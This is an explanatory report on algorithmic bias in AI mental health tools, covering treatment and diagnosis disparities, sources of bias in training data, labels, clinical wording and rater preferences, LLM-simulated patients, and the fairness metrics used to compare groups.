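# Algorithmic bias in AI mental health tools and its effects on minority groups

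## The tools, the groups and what counts as bias

Algorithmic bias in mental health care is a systematic difference in how an AI system treats or serves groups of people that the groups' needs do not justify. AI systems now estimate who is at risk of suicide, suggest psychiatric diagnoses and treatments, and talk with people in distress. This report calls any such system "mental health AI", including a general chatbot that someone confides in. These systems can work well on average but badly for some groups, such as Black patients or people describing depression in a second language.

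Minority groups here are those that differ from the majority in race, ethnicity, sexual orientation, gender identity, language, religion, disability or migration history, and are smaller or have less social power in the country under study. Researchers have studied some of these groups more than others. Much of the measured evidence compares Black and White Americans, and *Digital Mental Health Through an Intersectional Lens* (2026), a review of around 120 sources, notes that researchers treat LGBTQ+ people as one uniform group. Groups also overlap, and the same review reports that models that infer anxiety and depression from speech are less accurate for Black women in particular, which an average over all women could easily hide.

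### From risk scores to chatbots

The oldest kind of tool uses data from a person's health records, recorded speech or phone use to compute a risk score, such as the estimated chance of a suicide attempt. REACH VET, a programme of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, runs a statistical model over patients' health records and gives clinicians the names of those at highest risk. Someone has to choose the score at which a clinician steps in, and patients may never learn that they were scored.

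Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large amounts of text to produce text. A clinician can give one a written case and ask for a diagnosis or a treatment plan. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had to recognise major depression in vignettes, the short written cases that researchers use to test clinicians. Accuracy ranged from near chance to near perfect depending on the model, so a finding about one model should not be assumed to apply to another. Diagnostic suggestions can also come indirectly, through "AI scribes" that record a session and write the clinician's notes.

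Other tools are chatbots that reply directly to the person in distress. Wysa, a smartphone app, responds to the emotions in what a user types and offers self-help exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that works on habits of thought and action. As *Digital Mental Health Through an Intersectional Lens* points out, nobody designed the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini for mental health support, yet millions of Americans with mental health conditions use them for it. This makes it harder to check for bias, because the maker of a dedicated app can decide in advance which exercises it offers, while a general chatbot writes each reply afresh and its input includes anything the user has revealed, even unintentionally, about their identity.

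### When a difference is a bias

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in access, care or outcome, whatever its cause. Calling the difference a bias adds a judgement. McCalla and colleagues define algorithmic bias as what happens when computational systems repeatedly produce outcomes that "unfairly advantage or disadvantage a particular group", so their definition depends mainly on what counts as unfair. A test of sameness cannot settle that, as two cases show.

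Suppose two people tell a chatbot that they feel hopeless, and one adds that she is transgender. The chatbot gives both the national crisis number and also gives her the number of a line staffed by transgender people. It has treated the two differently because of identity, but this does not leave her worse off. The same sensitivity to identity would have left her worse off if the chatbot had omitted the national number, or had given her the specialized line instead of answering her question about medication.

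A screening questionnaire can ask everyone the same questions and still miss more people in one group than in another. McCalla and colleagues note that depressed men often show irritability, aggression or substance use instead of sadness and hopelessness, and that standard screening misses many of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 depressed women and 100 depressed men fill in a questionnaire that asks mostly about sadness and hopelessness. If 80 of the women but only 50 of the men report enough sadness to reach the cut-off, the questionnaire misses 20 women and 50 men. Men are not a minority group, but the same thing happens to any group whose distress takes a form that the test's designers did not have in mind.

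Many audits of language models rest on a formal version of the sameness test called "counterfactual fairness". Under this standard, a system is fair if changing a person's demographic attributes, and nothing else, would not change its output. The helpful chatbot fails this test, while the questionnaire passes. The standard makes more sense for diagnosis from a fixed list of symptoms, where a patient's race should usually make no difference, than for a supportive conversation, where a good listener takes account of who is talking.

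### The record of human care

AI is entering a mental health system that is already unfair. Among US adults with a mental illness, those from several minority groups are much less likely than White adults to get any treatment for it. The figures below come from *Mental Health Treatment among People Who Had a Mental Health Condition* (2025), a report on the 2024 national household survey by the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), a US federal agency.

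| Group | Adults with a mental illness who got treatment | Adjusted odds ratio, adults | Adolescents with major depression who got treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 57.9% | 1 (reference) | 67.7% |
| Hispanic | 44.1% | 0.62 | 53.2% |
| Black | 38.5% | 0.47 | 44.7% |
| Asian | 32.5% | 0.31 | too few for an estimate |

An odds ratio divides the odds of an event in one group by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference. The odds of treatment are 38.5 to 61.5, or 0.63, for Black adults and 57.9 to 42.1, or 1.38, for White adults, which gives an odds ratio of about 0.45. After SAMHSA adjusted for age, sex, education, region, type of county and poverty, the ratio rose only slightly, to 0.47, so poverty and education do not explain the gap. SAMHSA did not adjust for insurance or severity of illness, which might explain some of it.

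The gap remains in newer data. Black Health's *Mental Health Treatment for Black Adults*, which transcribes SAMHSA's tables for 2025, reports that 40.5% of Black adults with a mental illness received treatment, compared with 50.9% of all adults with a mental illness. SAMHSA reworded its treatment questions in mid-2024 and warns in its *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases* that the new estimates are not comparable with earlier ones, so the difference between 40.5% and the earlier 38.5% does not show an improvement.

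The pattern is similar in England, but its meaning is less certain. *Mental health treatment and service use*, by Clery, Morris and colleagues, reports that 18.4% of White British adults, 8.2% of Black adults and 4.1% of Asian adults were in treatment in the 2023/4 national survey. These figures cover all adults, with or without symptoms, because the survey reached too few people with symptoms in the smaller groups to compare them separately. Some of the difference could therefore reflect different levels of need, as the survey team acknowledges.

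Low treatment rates could come from patients not asking for care. In *Sorry, I'm Not Accepting New Patients*, Kugelmass (2016) tested what happens when they do ask. Each of 320 solo-practice psychotherapists in New York City, all listed in one insurer's directory, received two voicemails about a month apart. Both callers mentioned depression or anxiety, named the same insurance plan and asked for a weekday evening appointment. The two callers were of the same gender and social class, but listeners in a pre-test had recognised one caller's name and speech as Black and the other's as White.

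The American Sociological Association's *Study Finds Evidence of Racial and Class Discrimination Among Psychotherapists* reports that therapists offered appointments to 28% of White middle-class callers and 17% of Black middle-class callers. The rate for working-class callers was 8% for both races. With only about 13 offers from 160 calls for each race, there was little room for a racial gap to appear, so the equal rates are weak evidence that race had stopped mattering. Black working-class men got one offer for the time they wanted from 80 calls, while a fifth of the calls from White middle-class women produced such an offer. The experiment is ten years old and covers one city, but it isolates the therapist's decision, which a survey cannot do.

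People who do get care face a further disparity in diagnosis. The best documented one concerns schizophrenia, an illness marked by psychosis (hallucinations, delusions or disordered thinking). Olbert, Nagendra and Buck (2018), in *Meta-analysis of Black vs. White racial disparity in schizophrenia diagnosis*, pooled 55 American studies and found the odds of the diagnosis 2.42 times as high for Black as for White people, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.59 to 3.66. Structured interviews, in which the clinician works through set questions, did not remove the disparity. The odds ratio was 1.77 in studies that used them and 2.43 in those that did not, and chance could account for the difference between the two ratios. In 2024 van der Ven, Olino and colleagues, in *Ethnoracial Risk Variation Across the Psychosis Continuum in the US*, found a similar ratio of 2.07, but warned that results varied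 widely between studies and that most of the studies had a substantial risk of bias.

One long-standing explanation for this is that clinicians give too little weight to depression and mania in Black patients. Clinicians should diagnose schizophrenia only after ruling out a mood disorder, so overlooking mood symptoms makes that diagnosis more likely. *A Naturalistic Study of Racial Disparities in Diagnoses* (2018) checked this at clinics in New Jersey that had to screen every new outpatient for depression. Among patients diagnosed with schizophrenia, 8 of 43 African Americans and 2 of 80 White patients scored in the moderately severe to severe range for depression. This result fits the explanation but does not prove it, because only ten patients scored in that range and a high score on the questionnaire does not establish major depression.

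An older experiment described in the same paper provides stronger support. Stephen Strakowski and colleagues had clinicians interview 79 patients with mood disorders, then gave a second set of experts the transcripts with every racial cue removed. The clinicians who knew the patients' race recorded more of the classic symptoms of schizophrenia in African Americans than in White patients, but the experts who read the transcripts did not.

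Misdiagnosis probably does not explain the whole racial gap in schizophrenia diagnoses. In *Neighborhood social vulnerability and racial disparities in schizophrenia spectrum disorder prevalence*, Anglin, Olfson and colleagues (2025) used a national household sample of 4,764 adults, so their figures do not depend on who had sought care or on clinic records. Clinicians conducted structured interviews and found schizophrenia or a closely related disorder in 4.1% of Black and 1.2% of White adults. After the team adjusted for neighbourhood conditions, the odds ratio fell from 3.49 to 2.49 and was no longer statistically significant. However, the new confidence interval runs from 0.63 to 9.90, which is compatible with no gap or a very large one. A structured interview also does not by itself hide a patient's race from the interviewer. In Psychiatric Times' *Examining Ethnoracial Disparities in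 the Prevalence of Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* (2026), Olfson says that neighbourhood disadvantage may explain a meaningful part of the difference, but that clinicians should still watch for their tendency to diagnose schizophrenia too readily in Black patients with mood or trauma symptoms.

This dispute affects how to judge a model that shifts towards schizophrenia when the patient is Black. A defender of the model could appeal to Bayes' rule, by which the odds of a diagnosis equal the odds before seeing the symptoms multiplied by the weight of the symptoms. Prevalences of 4.1% and 1.2% give starting odds that differ by a factor of about 3.5, and identical symptoms would leave that factor in place. The arithmetic is right, but the prevalences may already include clinicians' errors. For the same reason, agreement with past human diagnoses is a poor measure of a model's fairness. If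 neighbourhood disadvantage drives the true part of the gap, race is a crude proxy for something a clinician could ask about. A group average also doesn't show whether a particular patient's mood symptoms have been properly assessed.

### Output, accuracy and outcome

People who argue about bias in mental health AI are often answering different questions. The simplest is whether a tool's output changes with identity. Researchers answer it with a counterfactual audit, in which they change only the stated or implied identity in a text and compare the results. McCalla and colleagues did this with 1,152 vignettes. The clinical text in each matched pair was identical to the character and only the description of the patient at the top differed, so any difference in diagnosis was caused by that description. The method cannot show why the model's output changed, and, as with the crisis line, a changed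 answer may be harmless or even better.

Whether a tool is less accurate or less helpful for a group is a separate question. A model that scores speech recordings may have no field for race to swap, and it can still miss depression more often in Black women. To find out, researchers need real cases from each group and a trustworthy answer for each case, which the history of schizophrenia diagnosis shows is hard to get. They then compare error rates between the groups, for which there are several competing statistical measures.

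Neither kind of test can show on its own whether the group ends up worse off, which is the question that matters most to patients. A biased suggestion does no damage if the clinician notices and overrules it, and an even-handed app can still widen a gap if it exists only in English, because it helps everyone except those who cannot read it. The effect also depends heavily on what care a person would otherwise have had. Somewhat weaker advice from a chatbot may help someone whose calls to therapists go unanswered, but harm someone who would otherwise have seen a good therapist. To measure the effect, researchers have to follow people over time, recording who used the tool, what care they went on to receive and how they fared compared with similar people who did not use it.

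## How training data and labels produce bias

A mental health tool can work worse for some groups even if nobody intended it, because models learn from examples that reflect who got care and how other people described them. A risk model usually learns from health records to reproduce the label recorded for each person, such as "depressed" or "not depressed". An LLM learns first by predicting the next word in web text, and later from people's ratings of its answers. Bias can enter through the records, the labels, the web text or the ratings.

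The best evidence that a particular feature of the training data or labels causes bias comes from changing that feature and seeing the model's output change. Researchers have done this for proxy targets, stigmatising wording in notes and the preferences of human raters. For under-representation, errors in recorded diagnoses and stereotypes in web text, the evidence comes more from arithmetic and from patterns in models' outputs, and those patterns usually have several possible explanations.

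### Too few examples from a group

Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error over all the examples, so a small group has little influence on the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 9,500 of 10,000 training records come from a majority group and 500 from a minority group whose depression shows more in bodily pain than in low mood. A rule based on low mood is right for 90% of the majority and 70% of the minority, so it makes 950 errors in the majority and 150 in the minority. Giving more weight to pain would correct 100 of the minority's errors but add 190 in the majority. Total error would rise, so training keeps the original rule. The model's overall accuracy is 89%, which doesn't show that its accuracy for the minority group is only 70%.

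A more flexible model could learn a separate pattern for each group, but it needs enough cases to distinguish a real pattern from chance. If a group has 500 people in the training data and a tenth of them are depressed, the model has 50 cases of depression to learn from in that group.

Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*, cite an earlier study in which suicide risk models performed poorly for under-represented groups, including Black and Native American patients. Under-representation in the training data may explain this result, but the same patients may also have sparser records and less reliable diagnoses. To isolate the effect of under-representation, researchers would have to retrain one model several times, varying only the group's share of the data. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social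 Media* (2021) reports that no earlier study that used computers to detect mental illness had compared performance across demographic groups at the training stage.

Adding more people from a group to the training data may not remove bias if their records contain less information. Ive and colleagues trained models to detect anxiety from the notes of patients at a children's hospital in Cincinnati. Girls made up between 36% and 69% of patients depending on age, but accuracy was 4% lower for adolescent girls than for boys, and the share of anxious patients whom the models missed was 9% higher. The boys' notes were on average 500 words longer. When the team removed the least informative sentences and replaced names and gendered pronouns with neutral words, the gap shrank by up to 27%, which shows that the text itself caused part of the gap, though most of it remained. Girls are not a minority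 group, but a minority group that sees clinicians less often could easily have notes with less information too.

### Errors in the recorded answers

Label bias means that errors in the recorded answers differ between groups. It is harder to notice than a shortage of examples because developers normally test a model against the same kind of records they trained it on.

Suppose that groups A and B each include 100 people with depression, and that clinicians have recorded it in 80 of them in group A and 60 in group B. A model that reproduces the records perfectly flags those 80 and 60 people. Measured against the records, its sensitivity (the share of people with the condition whom it flags) is 100% in both groups, but its true sensitivity is 80% in group A and 60% in group B. The model misses twice as many people with depression in group B as in group A, and no test based on these records can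 detect the difference.

The same records would make a better model look unfair. Suppose a second model finds all 100 depressed people in each group and flags nobody else. Measured against the records, its false positive rate would appear to be 2.2% in group A (20 of the 920 people with no diagnosis) and 4.3% in group B (40 of 940). A developer who trusted the records would conclude that the model over-diagnoses group B, and might adjust it to flag fewer people in that group, which would make it miss some who are depressed.

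*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a diabetes risk score trained on whether a doctor had diagnosed the disease. People who seldom see a doctor are less likely to be diagnosed, so the score underestimated risk in every group, but most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. A blood test can detect undiagnosed diabetes, but depression has no such test, so researchers would have to interview a sample of people, regardless of whether they had ever sought care, to find undiagnosed cases.

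The conditions for label bias exist in mental health. Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans with a mental illness are less likely than White Americans to get treatment, so clinicians have fewer chances to record a diagnosis. Recorded diagnoses can also be wrong, and a model trained on records in which clinicians had mistaken Black patients' mood disorders for schizophrenia would learn to repeat the mistake. How much these problems distort a particular depression model is unknown unless someone has checked its labels against independent interviews.

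### A target that measures something other than need

A model trained on accurate records can still make wrong predictions if those records measure the wrong thing. Developers often want to predict need for care, which nobody records directly, so they instead predict something that the data do contain.

The classic case comes from general medicine. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. It used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's costs for the following year. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted cost automatically qualified for the help. Cost seemed a sensible thing to predict, since sicker people generally need more care and the help was partly meant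 to save money.

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores, costs and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have almost the same costs, averaging $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients at the median score. But at the automatic cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To explain the lower costs, Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical barriers that keep patients from getting care, lower trust in the health system and doctors' own biases.

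The team then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a more direct test, the team trained new models on the same patients' data and changed only the target. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the target was total cost and 26.7% Black when it was the number of active chronic conditions. This is strong evidence that the choice of target produced much of the disparity.

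The program's maker confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. A new target that combined predicted cost with predicted health then reduced the bias by more than four fifths on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

Developers of mental health tools face a similar temptation to measure need by treatment, because prescriptions, therapy sessions and hospital admissions are easier to count than distress. Black adults with a mental illness get treatment less often than White adults with one, so even a model that predicted treatment perfectly would tend to rank Black adults too low if it were used to judge who needs treatment.

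### Stigmatising wording in clinical notes

Much of the psychiatric record is free text, in which clinicians can pass judgement on patients through their choice of words. One clinician might write that a man has pain of 10 out of 10, and another that he is "insisting" that his pain is a 10. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that found stigmatising language in 42.8% to 59.1% of several common types of hospital note. Clinicians also copy such phrases from one note into the next, as *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* points out, so a single irritated remark can stay in a patient's record for years.

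Clinical notes may contain more stigmatising language about minority patients. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* found that Black patients had higher odds than White patients of having stigmatising language in their notes, but also slightly higher odds of having language that respected their preferences and autonomy (odds ratio 1.19).

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested how LLMs respond to stigmatising wording. They wrote neutral vignettes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia (a condition of widespread pain), then made versions with the same vital signs and laboratory results but up to 21 stigmatising phrases. Some phrases cast doubt on the patient's symptoms, some blamed the patient for not following treatment, and others were derogatory. The team also varied the patients' names, ages,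 genders and races. They asked nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, to choose among four treatment options.

All nine models recommended less intensive treatment when the notes contained stigmatising language. A single such sentence had a statistically significant effect, and more sentences had a larger one. Expressions of doubt about symptoms influenced treatment most, and the effect was largest for fibromyalgia, which no laboratory test can confirm. The wording had far more effect than the patient's demographic details. A counterfactual audit that changed only the patient's race could therefore have found little bias in these models and missed the bias that comes from how clinicians describe patients.

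There are two reasons for caution about the size of the effect. First, the scoring treats more intensive care as better, but a larger opioid dose is not always the right choice. Second, some of the phrases imply different facts. "Frequently overuses oxycodone" suggests a different history from "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed", and a careful doctor might respond to that difference too. Part of the shift could therefore come from the model treating the note as accurate rather than from bias in the model itself, although this does not help a patient whose clinician unfairly chose the harsher phrase.

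Huang and colleagues ran the main test with the models' step-by-step reasoning off or at its minimum. They then turned up the reasoning of the most affected model for each condition, which reduced the shift but did not remove it. Asking the model to first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well.

The experiment put stigmatising wording in the notes the models read but did not train models on such notes, so it shows an effect only at the time of use. It also included no psychiatric condition. The effect on human readers does extend to psychiatry. *Words Matter*, a study of mental health records, describes vignette experiments in which stigmatising descriptions made clinicians' attitudes to patients more negative. An LLM that summarises a long psychiatric record will process many such judgements, often with few objective measurements to set against them.

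### Stereotypes in web text

The wording of clinical notes can bias a model even when a hospital's data are complete and correctly labelled. *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine* (2023) gives the example of BERT, an early language model, which would have learned from general text that "violence", "resist" and "non-compliance" are related. If developers adapt BERT to predict violence from psychiatric notes, and clinicians describe one group as "resisting" more often than another for the same behaviour, the model may overestimate that group's risk. The argument is theoretical, but if it is right, recruiting a more representative sample of patients would not solve the problem, because nobody is missing from the data.

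General text is also biased. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, summarises the argument by Bender and colleagues that who writes online, what developers collect and what their filters remove all favour already dominant views. If web pages mention an illness alongside one group much more often than its true prevalence in that group warrants, a model that learns to predict words will learn that association.

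A convincing test would trace a stereotype from the training text into the model's answers and compare both with the real population. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) attempts this for race, gender and disease, using GPT-4's outputs, US prevalence figures and web datasets that developers often train on. But developers rarely disclose the training data for commercial models, so the link between these datasets and GPT-4's answers remains uncertain.

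*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) comes closer to an experiment by comparing models trained on 89 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of healthcare text with models trained on general web text. The healthcare models recommended opioids too often for patients described as American Indian, Alaska Native, Middle Eastern or North African, and too rarely for elderly patients. The web-trained models had different patterns, so the training data seem to matter, and specialised medical text evidently does not guarantee fairness. However, the patterns also changed with the design of the model, so it is hard to say how much any one body of text contributed.

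Most other studies infer bias in the training data from a model's outputs. *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by having them write reports on 200 real cases, changing only the patient's stated race. When White and Black versions of the same patient were compared, GPT-3.5 projected the higher cost for the White version 59% of the time. GPT-4 was more balanced on cost but still tended to predict longer hospital stays for White patients. Both models are now obsolete, but the result is still instructive because American health care does spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. A model can learn from accurate descriptions of this disparity and then repeat it as if it were medical advice.

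Models can also use stereotypes to infer information that a patient never gave. Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, removed signs of gender from 958 social histories at a French hospital and asked nine open models to guess each patient's gender. The models could answer "uncertain", but many relied on occupation, typically guessing that manual workers were men and homemakers were women. Three models adapted for medicine were slightly more biased than the general models they came from. Five of nine human volunteers relied on similar stereotypes, so the models plausibly learned theirs from human writing. The experiment cannot confirm this because it did not change the training text.

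### The preferences of human raters

After an LLM has learned from web text, developers train it further on human judgements. Raters commonly see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers train the LLM to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters all overlook the same problem, the LLM may learn to overlook it too. Ouyang and colleagues, who used this method to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, acknowledged that their raters did not represent everyone who would use or be affected by the model. According to *Large Language Models*, the training made raters like the model's answers more but did not significantly improve its results on two tests of social bias.

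Raters from different groups disagree about what matters in a supportive conversation. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a small chatbot's replies to prompts about gender. Black participants rated the replies 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. The team then trained seven fairly small models separately on each group's ratings. The versions trained on White participants' ratings scored nearly five percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on Black participants' ratings.

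The experiment shows that changing who rates the answers changes how the model behaves. It does not show that White raters produce more caring chatbots, because the scores came from an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had itself learned from raters whose backgrounds are unknown. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but that figure depends on the experts' own idea of emotional awareness.

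In the most direct demonstration, reported in *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) deliberately put a gender bias into preference ratings and trained standard reward models on them. The models largely reproduced the bias. This is also good experimental evidence for label bias in general, since a rater's choice is a kind of label.

Existing reward models already have similar problems. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that they match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and sometimes reward harmful stereotypes. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. After machine translation of prompts and answers into African American Language, the models' agreement with the preferred answers fell by four percentage points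 on average, and all 17 scored the mainstream versions higher. On text written by people, however, only six favoured mainstream English and nine favoured African American Language, so awkward machine translation may explain some of the lower scores. The study did not examine who rated the answers the models learned from, so it cannot show that the raters caused these results.

### Simulated patients as training data

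Privacy rules make real psychiatric records hard to obtain, so developers may be tempted to have an LLM invent patients. Any bias in the LLM would then pass into the next tool's training data. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) checked whether such patients resemble a real population.

The test used the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that asks how often a person has had each of eight symptoms of depression, such as low mood, poor sleep and lack of energy. Each answer scores 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 24. Scores below 5 indicate minimal symptoms, and 10 is the usual threshold for moderate depression. Keough described 120 combinations of race, gender identity, income and relationship status to four inexpensive models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7. Each model answered as each kind of person 60 times, half from a clinician's description and half from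 a first-person one, which made 28,800 simulated patients. Keough compared their scores with those from NHANES, a US government health survey, for 2005 to 2018. The simulated averages below, for patients who are not transgender, are the survey averages plus the excess that Keough reports.

| Group | Survey average | Simulated average | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.91 | 7.15 | 4.24 |
| Black | 3.24 | 7.01 | 3.77 |
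| Hispanic | 3.15 | 7.11 | 3.96 |
| Asian | 2.16 | 6.08 | 3.92 |
| Low income | 4.25 | 9.73 | 5.48 |
| High income | 2.23 | 4.98 | 2.75 |

In every group that Keough could check, the simulated depression scores were too high, by 2.8 to 5.5 points. The simulation also got some differences between groups wrong. In the survey, Black adults scored 0.33 points higher than White adults and Hispanic adults 0.24 points higher, but in the simulation both differences were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The models disagreed about Black patients, with two scoring them higher than White patients and two scoring them lower. The simulation did reproduce the lower score of Asian adults.

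Some of the excess may come from the comparison with a household survey, because people score higher at a clinic. Keough estimates that only about half of the overall excess would remain against ordinary primary-care patients. Depression has also become more common, and using survey data from 2021 to 2023 reduces the excess by about one point, leaving at least 1.8 points in every group. The low-income patients' descriptions mentioned Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor Americans, and comparing these patients with people enrolled in it cuts their excess from 5.5 to 4.2 points. None of this readily explains the missing racial differences, because a shift that affected all groups equally would leave the gaps between them unchanged.

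The study also does not establish why the models behave this way. Keough leaves open the possibility that they learned a few stereotypes of a depressed person from their training text, or that they simply avoid the ends of any rating scale.

Reading the simulated cases one by one would not expose the problem, since 97.3% of the patients who scored 10 or more had the low mood or loss of interest that a diagnosis of major depression requires. The problem appears only when a developer treats the cases as a population, because about 18% of the simulated patients reached the threshold of 10, compared with 7.5% of adults in the survey. Suppose a screening tool catches 80% of people above the threshold and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Its flags would be correct 64% of the time among the simulated patients, but only 39% of the time among real adults. A developer who tested the tool on the simulation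 would badly underestimate the share of its flags that are false alarms.

Training a tool on these simulated patients could be worse, because none of the 14,400 who were not transgender scored 20 or more, the range for severe depression. About one in 170 real adults does. A tool trained only on those patients would have no examples of the people who most need it. Fairness tests on the simulated data would also be unreliable, because a researcher could find no sign of the Black-White difference and wrongly conclude that the groups have equal needs.

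Developers have no suitable benchmark for transgender people. The models gave transgender women an average score 2.7 points above that of other women, and transgender men 3.4 points above other men. The US government asked about both depression and gender identity in a 2022 national survey, but according to Keough it has not released the two sets of answers together. Developers therefore have no national figures to help them tell whether those differences reflect real distress, a stereotype or both.

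## How performance is compared between groups

To find out whether a tool works for everyone, researchers have to calculate its results for each group separately. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, call this a disaggregated evaluation and point out that the choices researchers make in designing one can change its conclusions. For a tool that flags people at risk, the conclusions depend heavily on which kind of error researchers count. For a chatbot, which usually flags nobody, researchers must also decide how to convey the user's identity and how to score free-text replies.

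### Four counts and the measures built from them

Suppose a screening tool flags some people as depressed, and a careful interview then establishes who is depressed. True positives (TP) are depressed people whom the tool flags, and false negatives (FN) are depressed people whom it misses. False positives (FP) are people without depression whom it flags, and true negatives (TN) are people without depression whom it does not flag.

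Sensitivity is TP as a share of all depressed people, and the false positive rate is FP as a share of everyone without depression. Specificity is 100% minus the false positive rate. The PHQ-9, a common nine-question depression questionnaire, had a sensitivity and specificity of 88% at a cut-off of 10 when its developers first tested it, according to *Measurement invariance of the patient health questionnaire-9 depression scale*. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct, which is what a clinician most wants to know about a flagged patient.

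The table shows these measures for an invented tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two groups of 1,000 people. The groups differ only in their base rate, the share of people who are depressed.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / everyone | 100 / 1,000 = 10% | 50 / 1,000 = 5% |
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 80 / 100 = 80% | 40 / 50 = 80% |
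| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 90 / 900 = 10% | 95 / 950 = 10% |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 80 / 170 = 47% | 40 / 135 = 30% |
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 170 / 1,000 = 17% | 135 / 1,000 = 13.5% |

A flag is right 47% of the time in group A and 30% of the time in group B, even though the error rates are identical, because group B has fewer depressed people and slightly more people the tool can wrongly flag.

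Whether this tool is fair depends on the standard. It meets equalised odds, which requires the same sensitivity and false positive rate in both groups. It fails predictive parity, which requires the same PPV in both groups, and demographic parity, which requires it to flag the same share of each group.

Some tools give a probability instead of a yes or no. A tool that predicts depression is calibrated within a group if, at each score, the share of the group's members who are depressed matches the score. For example, about 20% of those with a score of 20% are depressed. As a formula, P(depressed | score = s, group) = s for every score s.

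### Why the measures conflict

A developer generally cannot make a tool meet all of these standards at once, as two papers showed independently after a dispute about criminal justice. Journalists at ProPublica had examined COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as White people to have been rated high-risk. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both races.

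Both sides were right about the numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the four quantities in the dispute are tied together by one equation, where p is the base rate:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

If a score has the same positive predictive value (PPV) and sensitivity in two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for the two groups have to differ. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so a score with equal PPV for both groups could not also have had equal false positive and false negative rates.

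By the same equation, the PPV in group B would rise to 47% if sensitivity stayed at 80% and the false positive rate fell from 10% to 4.7%. That would require better information about the people in that group. Without it, the developer could raise the cut-off for group B. If the tool then flagged 30 depressed people and 34 others, its PPV would be 47%, but it would miss 20 of the 50 depressed people instead of 10.

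In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for probability scores. They considered three fairness criteria: scores are calibrated within each group, people who have the condition get the same average score in both groups, and so do people who do not have it. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

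The reason is algebraic. Let x be the average score of people without the condition and y the average score of people with it, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. Calibration means that a group's average score equals its base rate p, so p = (1 − p)x + py. This rearranges to x = (1 − y) × p / (1 − p). In the example above, p / (1 − p) is 1/9 for group A and 1/19 for group B. The same x and y can satisfy the equation for both groups only if y is 1 and x is 0, so everyone with the condition scores 100% and everyone else scores 0%.

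Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the groups' base rates are close to equal. The theorem also applies to human judgement, so a psychiatrist who estimated risks for two groups with different base rates would face the same conflict. However, the base rates in a dataset may be wrong because of label bias, in which case part of the conflict comes from errors in the records.

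A tool can also meet all three conditions without being useful. If two groups both have a base rate of 10%, a tool that gives every person a score of 10% meets the conditions, but a clinician can't use the scores to identify who needs help.

### Which errors matter for which decision

A tool usually cannot satisfy every standard, so the choice between them should depend on what happens to the people it flags. Chouldechova analysed the case where being flagged leads to a harsher penalty, and noted that in other settings it leads to help. In mental health, being flagged can lead to either outcome.

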